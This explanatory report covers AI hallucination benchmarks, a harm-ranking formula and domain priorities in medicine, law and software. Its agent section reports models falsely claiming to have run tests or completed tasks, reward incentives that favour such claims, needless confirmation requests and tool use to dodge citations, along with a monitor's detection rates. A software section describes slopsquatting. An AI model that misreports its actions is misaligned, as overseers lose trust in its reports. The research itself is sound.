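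A claim fails this test if the cited source doesn't contain it, even if it is true, or if a single detail is unsupported. The figures therefore don't measure how often statements are false. In one example, a model gave the correct reference for SimpleQA and described parts of it accurately, but the claim failed because the model said that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's designers chose questions with answers that shouldn't change over time. The rates without search are also higher than you would expect in ordinary use, because the test requires a model to give detailed references from memory. The averages combine failed claims with failed programming answers, so they are mainly useful for comparing models.

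On research questions, search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with content that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. These categories overlap heavily because an invented paper can't support anything. Subtracting the bad references from the total failure rate gives the share of claims that cited a real paper that didn't support them. For Claude without search, that is 84.0 − 38.6, or 45.4%.

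| Model, research questions | Invented or wrong reference | Real reference that doesn't support the claim | Second kind as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 88% |

Search removed most of the bad references in both Claude and GPT-5.2. It also halved Claude's unsupported claims about real papers but barely changed GPT-5.2's, so almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from citing papers that exist.

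Search probably changes the cause of these unsupported claims. Without search, a model may remember a paper's title but not its findings, so it guesses them. That is a knowledge gap, even though the answer is also unfaithful to the paper it cites. With search, the model could in principle read the findings, so either it didn't get the full text or it misreported what it read.

Limited access to full text seems to explain part of the problem. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't directly open PDFs from the links they found, although many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The judge that graded the models could read these files. Claude cited more encyclopedias and similar sources, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. That may have made Claude's claims easier to support, but a researcher might still prefer the papers.

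In a check on ten answers to research questions, with more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content. The two annotators agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on references and 92.5% on content. A difference of a few points between models therefore means little, but the drop in Claude's failure rate is much too large for judging errors to explain.

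Users are also more likely to miss an unsupported claim than an invented reference, because they can look up a title in seconds but have to read a paper to find out what it supports. The human check took around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim.

Developers of search-assisted models should therefore first reduce misreadings of cited sources and claims that go beyond them. Giving the model the full text, including PDFs, instead of short extracts can help. Removing the last invented references would help less, at least on research questions, where they cause only 12% to 24% of the remaining failures. Source quality is the next priority for a system that searches the open web, and could be the first if the system draws on forums or satire. It matters much less for a system restricted to a library that experts have checked.

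### Size, long conversations and obscure topics

Larger models did better on HalluHard. In the GPT-5 family, the average failure rate fell from 85.1% for the nano model to 75.9% for mini and 71.8% for the standard model. In the Claude 4.5 family, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest, to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. Size helped more consistently here than on AA-Omniscience, where it was a poor guide to how often models guessed. One likely reason is that a model can avoid an error on AA-Omniscience by declining to answer, while HalluHard calls for a detailed answer with references, so knowledge matters more.

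None of these comparisons involved search, so they don't show whether a small model would be worse at reporting the contents of pages it had found. The standard model was also only slightly better on research questions, failing on 91.1% of its claims compared with 96.9% for GPT-5-nano.

Extra reasoning had a less consistent effect. On the law questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of its claims with no reasoning and on 25.7% at the highest setting, but it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one. More reasoning made no real difference to Claude Opus 4.5. Both models cited more sources as they reasoned more, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

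Fan and colleagues found that models failed more often later in conversations about law, research and medicine. A model receives the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, each time it answers, so it can base its next answer on a false reference it gave earlier. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of the 166 bad references from its first answers (about 20%). Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

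Most models repeat so few references that repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model can also build on an earlier false claim without citing the same paper, and follow-up questions may ask for more detail than the first. The trend was the opposite in programming, where conversations tend to start with a broad request and narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less to invent.

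It would make sense for developers of search assistants to check an answer's references before adding it to the conversation history, so they can correct a mistake before it influences later answers. A test that asks only one question per conversation would not measure the benefit to later answers.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared obscure things that exist with things they had made up. For example, they asked for the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist and for the gallery representing an artwork that doesn't exist. In both art and research, the models gave false answers more often about the obscure items and abstained more often on the invented ones.

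Their explanation is that the training text contains some trace of an obscure painting but none of an invented one. A vague association gives a model a small chance of guessing correctly, and accuracy-based grading rewards the attempt. This is plausible, though the researchers didn't examine the models' training data.

A model that decides for itself when to search may look up a completely unfamiliar name but rely on memory for a slightly familiar one, where it is most likely to be wrong. A test made up only of invented names will therefore tend to make models look more cautious than they are. It is safer for a model to search for any specific detail about an obscure subject, even if it can produce an answer without searching.

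### Working from a supplied document

When a user supplies the document, the model doesn't need to find a source, but it still has to report what the text contains and recognise what is missing. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, which the commercial research site AIMultiple updated in August 2026, tests whether a model invents evidence for a figure that a long document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 avoided this on 98.1% of the test and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so on only 81.4%.

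Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. With 204 questions, each answer is worth about half a percentage point, so the small differences near the top are not important. The test also covers only one type of unfaithful answer. A model could avoid inventing a missing figure and still reverse the meaning of a sentence in the source.

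CiteVQA, a benchmark from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests whether a model can show where in a document it found an answer. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, the benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs averaging 40.6 pages. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly and identifies the exact paragraph, table or figure that contains the answer.

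GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers alone but 59 when it also had to locate the evidence correctly, so roughly a third of its correct answers came with the wrong evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best combined score of the 20 models, at 76. The strongest open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, scored 22.5, and most smaller open models scored below 10.

When a model gives a correct answer but cites the wrong passage, its only false claim is that the passage supports the answer. This is still a serious problem for an auditor or lawyer who needs to check the answer, because the passage may contain nothing relevant.

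A model that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage may have already known the answer and attached a passage to it, or it may have read the right passage and pointed to the wrong one. The benchmark's designers tried to rule out the first explanation by removing each document and checking whether a model could still answer. That helps, but a different model could know facts that the one they used did not.

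Layout also accounts for some of the difficulty. Even top models scored only about 63 points on newspapers and magazines, against 85 on academic and technical documents, which have more regular pages. Qwen found the right page less than 58% of the time, while the Gemini 3 models did so more than 87% of the time. The combined score therefore depends on how well a model finds things on a page as well as on its faithfulness, so it doesn't measure how often models misreport a document.

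The two benchmarks suggest that priorities differ between models. A model that still invents missing figures, as Claude Opus 4.8 does on HALC-Bench, should first learn to report that the document doesn't contain them. For models that rarely invent figures, the more urgent task is linking each claim to a passage that supports it. Small open models need the most work on this, and a developer who uses one should have a separate program check the passage before showing the answer.

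Closed-book tests are a poor way to choose a model for this work because they measure the facts it has stored. In document work, a model that already knows the answer can seem to have read the document when it hasn't. A better test includes documents that deliberately contradict well-known facts, so that a model can't get the right answer from memory.

### False reports by agents

An agent can misreport its own actions as well as its sources. It might say it ran a program's tests when it didn't, or that it read a file it couldn't open. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken and tasks it had completed.

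OpenAI calls this *deception*, which it defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. The definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, though the word suggests one. A false report of an action also counts as an unfaithful answer.

OpenAI tested for such reports by giving models tasks they couldn't complete. In one test, it asked questions about images but removed all the images. A well-behaved model would say the image was missing, but o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time. In another test, OpenAI broke the web browsing tool. It also used programming tasks with obstacles that the agent couldn't overcome, such as missing network access.

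| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible programming tasks | 47% | 17% |

The percentages are the shares of answers that OpenAI classified as deceptive. The improvement is far larger than the small one between the same two models on SimpleQA. Training a model to admit that an image is missing seems much easier than training it to recognize which facts it can't recall reliably, because it can detect a missing image by checking its input.

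Training by reward helps explain why o3 did so badly. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a completed task and nothing for admitting failure, but misses 20% of false claims of success. A false claim then earns 0.2 points on average, more than admitting failure does. OpenAI changed this incentive for gpt-5-thinking by giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

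The tests closely resemble this training, which included broken tools and missing inputs, so they may overstate the improvement elsewhere. OpenAI also ran an automated monitor on the models' written reasoning in conversations representative of ordinary use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. The reduction was a little over half, compared with about 90% on the missing-image test.

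On an internal set of examples, 81% of the answers the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive answers. The 81% figure depends on how common deception is in the examples, so it could be lower in ordinary conversations. The monitor counted several kinds of behaviour, some of them minor. The model gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category because it more often left out sources that its instructions required, though in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

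OpenAI was measuring its own models, and less evidence comes from independent sources. In a September 2025 post on the website of HAL, Princeton's agent evaluation project, Peter Kirgis reported that GPT-5 was more precise than o3 and guessed less on a set of web search tasks. This comparison supports the claim that GPT-5 is more cautious when it uses tools, but it doesn't test whether the model reports its actions truthfully.

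False reports have also taken new forms. When OpenAI repeated its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, it added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A fixed set of tests for missing images and broken tools would not have detected either.

For agents, the first priority should be truthful reports of what they did and what they failed to do. If an agent reports that its tests passed when they failed, the mistake may go unnoticed until the program is in use, whereas an accurate report lets someone correct the code. These reports are also easier to check than most factual claims, because the system can keep a record of every command and file. A developer can automatically compare the agent's final message with that record, and require the agent to show the output of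 any test it claims to have run.

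## How should harm decide which error comes first?

The most frequent error in a product isn't necessarily the one to fix first, because some errors do much more damage than others. A simple estimate of the damage from one kind of error is:

expected harm = relevant queries × error rate × chance the error goes unnoticed × harm per unnoticed error

The relevant queries are those that could produce the error. For invented citations, these are requests that call for a citation. The harm includes damage to people who never saw the answer, such as a lawyer's client. The formula leaves out errors that users notice, although these also waste time and reduce trust.

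### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. The queries are for one month.

| Product and error | Queries | Error rate | Chance unnoticed | Harm each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health chatbot, misconceptions | 10,000 | 2% | 0.8 | 5 | 800 |
| Health chatbot, obscure facts | 2,000 | 20% | 0.5 | 2 | 400 |
| Legal research tool, misconceptions | 500 | 2% | 0.3 | 5 | 15 |
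| Legal research tool, invented citations | 20,000 | 5% | 0.2 | 20 | 4,000 |

The health chatbot makes 400 errors about obscure facts, of which users miss 200, and 200 errors that repeat misconceptions, of which users miss 160. The misconceptions still do twice as much harm in total, because each one that users miss does 2.5 times as much damage.

Switching to a different language model could change that order. If the error rate on obscure facts were 40% instead of 20%, both kinds of error would do 800 units of harm, and the share of questions that leading models answer wrongly on AA-Omniscience has varied by far more than a factor of two.

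The order for the legal tool is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Invented citations are estimated to do about 267 times as much harm as misconceptions, so the estimates would have to be very wrong to reverse the order.

The error to work on first is the one where a given amount of work would remove the most harm, which may not be the one that does the most harm in total. Suppose that post-training has already dealt with the easy misconceptions, and another month's work on the health chatbot would remove only 10% of the harm the remaining ones do, or 80 units. If spending that month on teaching the model to abstain would halve the errors about obscure facts, it would remove 200 units. Working on misconceptions would be the better use of the month only if it removed more than a quarter of their harm.

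A model trained to abstain will also sometimes decline questions it would have answered correctly. If the training lost 100 correct answers worth half a unit each, the net benefit would fall from 200 to 150. The training would still be the better use of the month in this example, but with a more cautious model, the lost answers could easily outweigh the errors avoided.

### Which errors do people notice?

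The chance that an error goes unnoticed is probably the hardest of the four numbers to estimate, since people can't report the errors they missed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations. More than half of those people said they recognized the errors mainly by poor content quality, so they would often have missed a false answer that was well written. One participant had noticed no hallucinations but couldn't rule them out.

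*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. The study used three language models from 2023 and 2024 to write a true answer, an answer with a minor error and an answer with a major error to each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA. Then 560 people rated the accuracy of some of these answers from 1 to 5. Some people saw only the answer, some also saw three Google results, and some ran a search themselves.

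| | True answer | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| With search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| With their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

People who saw only the answer rated minor errors almost as highly as true answers, and major errors near the middle of the scale. Showing search results roughly doubled the gap in ratings between true answers and minor errors. The results probably helped because about nine in ten contained a correct answer, which wouldn't be true for an obscure subject.

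We can't calculate from these ratings how likely an error is to go unnoticed, but they suggest that subtle errors are more likely to than glaring ones. That is worrying because a small change to a fact, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose, can do a lot of damage.

The experiment doesn't show whether people miss familiar misconceptions more often than invented facts. The language models wrote the false answers on request, so many of them may not match anything people already believe, and Nahar and colleagues left out questions about superstitions. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) comes a little closer, reporting that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. But popular myths and well-formed citations to nonexistent cases are both likely to seem plausible, so this finding doesn't show which people miss more often.

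### How often do people check?

In the survey behind *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content, 51.6% said this of numbers, and 47.7% said it of work-related output. Mathematical mistakes and invented references were among the most common experiences that had led them to check.

Observed behaviour differs from what the survey figures suggest. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students rarely opened the sources. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and someone can assess an answer without using its references, but these results are a reason to be cautious about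 the survey figures.

A larger experiment found that whether people check a chatbot's answer depends mainly on the person. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked the chatbot's answer and others never did. Their existing trust in chatbots affected whether they checked more than the properties of the answer did.

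If that holds generally, errors are easier to compare. Suppose 40% of a product's users check every answer and catch every error, and the rest check nothing. Then 60% of every kind of error goes unnoticed, so the order in which to tackle them depends only on the number of queries, the error rate and the harm. But all six questions were short and factual, and participants got £0.10 for each one they answered, so they had little reason to treat any answer as more serious than another.

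People may check more when more is at stake. In the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. This affects the last factor in the formula, which has to be the average harm of the errors that users *miss*. For example, suppose half of a chatbot's errors do 9 units of harm if missed and the other half do 1 unit, an average of 5. If users miss 60% of the serious errors and all of the trivial ones, the average harm of a missed error is 4. Using 5 would overstate the total by a quarter.

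### Should misconceptions come first?

Lin and colleagues made an early case for giving imitative falsehoods special attention. They argued that informative false answers, which often echo popular misconceptions, are more likely to deceive people. They also argued that ordinary question-answering tests were less likely to cover such errors. They suspected that false answers about law or health were more likely to deceive than ones about proverbs or fairy tales. Their other argument, that bigger models would make the problem worse, no longer seems to apply.

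The best argument for putting misconceptions first is that people have little reason to question something they have heard before. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which users failed to check results that confirmed their beliefs. Even checking may not help. In other experiments they cite, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Someone who looks up a myth may find several pages that repeat it, rather than the empty results that an invented court case should produce.

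Misconceptions also reach many people in the same form. The formula counts a thousand copies of one error the same as a thousand different errors, but the copies can be harder to catch because people who compare answers will find the same one. Asking a second chatbot may not help either, since models trained on similar text could well share a misconception, as the largest models often did on TruthfulQA in 2021. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted other AI sources tended to be more accurate, while web searches made no such difference. But the researchers had scripted their own chatbot's wrong answers, so there was no particular reason for other chatbots to give the same ones.

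A repeated misconception is easier for the developer to fix, however, because one correction can remove every copy. Preventing invented birthdays requires a general change in how readily the model guesses.

False answers may end up on web pages and then in the training text of later models. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) raises this possibility for AI errors in general, drawing on other researchers' work. This risk seems a weak reason to tackle misconceptions first, because it supports preventing inventions at least as strongly. One more page adds little to a myth that already appears on thousands, but an invented founding year for a village school could become the only answer on the web, and the next model might then learn it as an imitative falsehood.

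However, many users already believe the misconception, so hearing it from a chatbot may change nothing. Suppose 60% of the health chatbot's users would have acted on the same false belief anyway. The average harm the chatbot adds then falls from 5 units to 2, and the total falls from 800 to 320, so misconceptions rank below errors about obscure facts.

This adjustment makes sense if the chatbot would otherwise give no answer, because those users would keep their false belief. If it would otherwise give a correct answer, some of them might have changed their minds, so the failure to correct them is part of the harm. A health service that launches a chatbot to inform people should count that failure. Asking also gives the chatbot an unusually good opportunity to correct the belief.

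Famous misconceptions are also rarer in current models, and they are easy to check if someone thinks to. Both points are much less true of false beliefs within a profession.

Imitative falsehoods should come first where many people ask about a subject on which a false belief is common and dangerous to act on. Elsewhere, they should usually come later, because they are less frequent and that outweighs any extra difficulty in noticing them. People plausibly miss them more often than invented facts, but none of these experiments compares the two.

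### Who should decide?

A company that trains a general-purpose model can't know the numbers in the formula for every use, since the same model may help both a pharmacist and a novelist. Kalai and colleagues partly concede this in their 2025 preprint, writing that the ideal penalty for an error might reflect its likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The journal version adds that they could find only a vague ranking in OpenAI's own guidance, which puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying how much worse a wrong answer is.

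This is a serious objection to a single list of priorities for all uses. It is less serious for a *deployer*, an organisation that builds a model into a product for particular users. A deployer can count its queries and have people check a sample of the answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) did something similar with 800 answers from real conversations with 25 models and found hallucinations in 251. Of those, 157 conflicted with facts and 85 with the user's input. Counting queries and checking answers covers the first two factors in the formula. The deployer still has to estimate how many errors users miss and how much harm those do, but it is far better placed to do so than the developer.

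The estimates often don't have to be precise, either. A tenfold error in any one number wouldn't change the order for the legal tool, but it could for the health chatbot, so the chatbot's deployer should either get better data or divide the work between the two problems.

Another option, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, is for the deployer to state a confidence threshold in the *system message*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The developer then only has to train the model to follow whatever threshold it is given, without knowing how harmful each error is. In their tests, four leading models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but they remained overconfident.

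The formula can be used to set the threshold for how confident a model should be before it answers. The expected harm of a wrong answer is the chance that it goes unnoticed times the harm it then does. For the legal tool's citations, that is 0.2 × 20, or 4 units. If a correct citation is worth 1 unit, the model should give one only when it is more than 80% confident. For obscure health facts, the expected harm is 0.5 × 2, or 1 unit, and the threshold is 50%.

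Thresholds work best for knowledge gaps, where the model has some sign that it is guessing. They help much less with misconceptions, because a model that has learned a popular falsehood may be 95% confident in it and would state it under either threshold. A single threshold also can't distinguish between errors of different sizes or directions. For example, overestimating a lift's weight limit is much worse than underestimating it.

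User satisfaction is a poor substitute for an estimate of harm, because people can be happy with an error they haven't noticed. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, search results helped people spot errors but lowered their overall rating of the language model from 3.55 to about 3.3 out of 5. A company that judged its product by user ratings would therefore have a reason to remove a feature that protects its users.

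The developer can't leave the whole decision to deployers, because most of them can't retrain the model to remove a misconception or make it follow a threshold. Developers also deploy chatbots of their own. OpenAI, for example, runs ChatGPT and can use its conversations to estimate what people ask and how often the answers are wrong.

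## How do the priorities differ between medicine, law, software and public information?

In law and programming, the first problem to fix in a general-purpose chatbot is that it invents court cases and software packages. Answers about public services more often go wrong because they are outdated or leave out an exception. Medicine needs two orders of priority, one for advice to the public and another for tools that write up consultations. The evidence is weakest for medicine, so these orders are based mainly on how the errors arise and who can notice them.

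### Medicine: advice to the public

People who ask a chatbot for health advice often can't tell whether the answer is right, and they may act on it without asking anyone else. They are least likely to question an answer that fits a false belief they already hold. For example, if someone asks how many days of antibiotics to take for flu, a model that replies with a number gives bad advice, even if the number would be right for a bacterial infection, because antibiotics don't work against flu.

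The same model may answer correctly if someone asks whether antibiotics cure flu. The error would then be sycophancy rather than a misconception learned in training, and more medical knowledge wouldn't fix it. BrokenMath showed that a capable model can accept a false premise in mathematics, but the rate in medicine could be very different.

Some false details in users' questions have nothing to do with medical knowledge. If a parent misreads a label and tells a model that a syrup contains 5 mg per spoonful when it contains 50 mg, the model will recommend ten times the intended dose even if it calculates correctly. The model can't detect the mistake, so the safest response is to ask the parent to check the label before using the answer.

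HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports a test whose results are less alarming than the headline. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether more than 700 claims were true or false, using ten prompts with the same wording. About 80% of the verdicts were right. The "D" comes from adjusting for guessing, which would be right half the time. ChatGPT gained 30 of the possible 50 percentage points above chance, or 60%.

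For several claims, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times, which looks more like guessing than a misconception. The test is weak evidence about health advice in particular, because HealthDay doesn't give the number of medical claims and the research appeared in a business journal.

Dangerous false beliefs, including those users already hold, are the best candidate to tackle first in advice to the public. Guesses about obscure facts, such as how two rarely used drugs interact, come second. This order assumes that the model already abstains fairly well. If it guesses freely, teaching it to abstain should come first.

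### Medicine: clinical notes

A tool that drafts the record of a consultation needs to report what the doctor and patient said, and most of its errors will be unfaithful to that conversation. If a patient mentions that penicillin gives them a rash, a note that reads "no known allergies" contradicts the conversation, while a note with nothing about allergies omits an important part of it.

An omission isn't a hallucination, because the note makes no false statement, but it can do the same damage if the next doctor assumes that a patient with no recorded allergy has none.

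The doctor who was in the room is the person most likely to catch either error, because anyone who reads the note later has only the note. The doctor can spot an addition by reading the note, but to spot an omission they have to remember something that isn't on the page. Routine additions are also easy to miss. If the note records that the patient's chest sounded clear, a doctor who listens to dozens of chests a week may not remember skipping this one.

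Additions and reversals should come first because they put false evidence on the record. A developer can also look for them by comparing each sentence with a transcript. Omissions are harder to test for because someone has to decide what the note should have included, but they need measuring at the same time, since penalising only additions would encourage very short notes.

The tool's medical knowledge can even cause errors here. If a doctor says the wrong dose and the tool silently writes the usual one, the record doesn't show what the patient heard. It would be better to record the spoken dose and flag it.

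### Law: what the court cases show

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, describes the best-known legal example. In 2023, lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

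A database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). In June, the worldwide total was about 1,600. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported 1,116 cases in the United States at that point.

The number of cases depends on what the compiler counts. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and he had 59 British cases in June. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) also includes suspected cases and reached 100 in October.

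These totals don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. They also miss many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that courts don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions by American state trial courts never reach the databases where Charlotin could find them.

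For the same reason, the database can't show which chatbot is the least reliable. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined lawyers' cases up to October 2025 and found that half of those naming a tool involved ChatGPT. A tool that many lawyers use will appear often even if it makes relatively few mistakes.

Sources also disagree about whether hallucinations in court filings are accelerating. *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) says they are, citing 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 and 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both sets of figures could be correct if the first quarter had unusually many cases, but a fall in two successive quarters is hard to call acceleration. The fall doesn't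 show that models improved, either, because lawyers may have checked more carefully.

The cases are more useful for showing what kinds of error reach a court. According to Legal Reader, a company called LawDistrict examined 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Misrepresentations are probably more common than this suggests, because a judge can check whether a case exists much faster than whether a lawyer has described it correctly.

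### Law: an error rate, and who can check

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against two legal databases. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did statistically significantly worse again, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. OpenAI has since released newer models.

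The models produced about ten citations per task on average, and 6.57% of citations were bad. If bad citations occurred independently, about half of all drafts with ten citations would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain drafts, which would lower that share, but newer models cite more cases per document, which would raise it.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI could catch such errors. They took about 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs written before lawyers widely used AI, added 300 entries from an earlier dataset, and inserted five kinds of errors. The best result they describe came from GPT-5 working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web.

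| Error | What a checker needs | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | A list of cases | 100% |
| The reference belongs to a different case | A list of cases | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The quotation isn't exact | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbering | 18.2% |

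The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official numbering. The table doesn't show how often GPT-5 flagged correct citations as wrong, which matters to a court that has to follow up every warning.

Developers of general-purpose chatbots should tackle invented cases first. These cases are the largest group in LawDistrict's analysis, and a developer can catch nearly all of them by looking up each citation before the chatbot shows its answer. The lookup matters most for people without a lawyer, who, according to Legal Reader, account for 60% of the American cases. They often can't use commercial databases. An opposing lawyer or a judge may catch an invented case, but only after someone has filed it.

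Asking a chatbot to correct its own work is a poor substitute for checking it. In May 2026 a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. The Straits Times reported that a clerk had found fabricated quotations in an earlier draft, and that the lawyer had asked Claude to fix them and then filed the result without reading it.

For legal research tools that search a database of real cases, the first priority should instead be to describe and quote those cases accurately. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. These rates can't be compared with ChatGPT's 6.57%, because the two tests used different questions and counted different things. But they show that connecting a model to a legal database didn't eliminate hallucinations,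 despite what some sellers implied. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes how most of the main companies overclaimed and later backtracked.

United States v. Farris, an American appeal court case from April 2026, is an example. Charlotin lists the tool as Westlaw CoCounsel, and the errors as two false quotations from cases and one invented piece of legal commentary. The court disqualified the lawyer. One case can't show what is typical, but this one fits HalluHard's results when models with search answer research questions.

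### Software: invented packages

Programmers install much of their code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has registered that name, the same command installs the attacker's code.

This attack is called *slopsquatting*. As described in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), an attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the package names they invent and uploads malicious packages under those names. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of his study costs about $1,160.

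The usual figures for how often models invent packages are from 2024, when Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models. They found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open ones. Churilov gave the same roughly 40,000 prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of responses with an invented package |
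|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last on one measure and first on the other because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

The best commercial models have hardly improved on this test since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 3.59%. The large gap between commercial and open models has closed, at least for DeepSeek's models. Churilov didn't test small open models, which may still do much worse. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, and the true rates could be higher.

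These numbers are also lower than the 4.6% to 6.1% reported in earlier versions of the paper. Those versions counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name for installation and another in code. The image library Pillow, for example, appears in code as PIL.

Models suggested 2,282 names that didn't exist at the time. Roughly six months later, 25 of them (about 1%) had appeared in a registry, and at least one of those contained malware. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so the others may be harmless. More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

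All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, which let him test whether publication attracts attackers. He found no sign that it did, but the study could have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

Checking that a package exists before installing it isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the packages that small models hallucinated were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. These would all pass an existence check. Churilov's rates would exclude them too, because he counts a name as invented only if no such package existed at the time. A safer check also looks at a package's age and how widely people use it, or allows only packages from an approved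 list.

### Software: which errors a compiler or test exposes

Models also invent parts of real packages, such as functions and settings. HalluHard's programming questions test for these errors. Many of them are less dangerous than an invented package name because they stop the code from running.

| Error | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| A package that nobody has registered | The installation fails |
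| A package name that an attacker has registered | A security check or an approved list; the installation succeeds |
| An invented function in a compiled language | Usually the compiler, before the program runs |
| An invented function in Python or JavaScript | Running that line, so a test must reach it |
| An invented setting that the package ignores | A test of what the setting should do |
| A real function that gives the wrong result | A test with a known correct answer |

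A *compiler* translates a program into a form the computer can run, and in many languages it rejects calls to functions that don't exist. Python normally looks for a function only when it reaches the line that uses it. An invented function in code that handles a rare failure could therefore stay hidden until that failure happens and the program needs the code to work.

For a coding assistant, invented package names should come first, even though attackers have registered few of them. A single malicious package can expose a company's passwords and data, ordinary tests may never reveal it, and checking package names automatically takes little effort. Code that runs but does the wrong thing comes second because programmers already test for it, although it is probably far more common.

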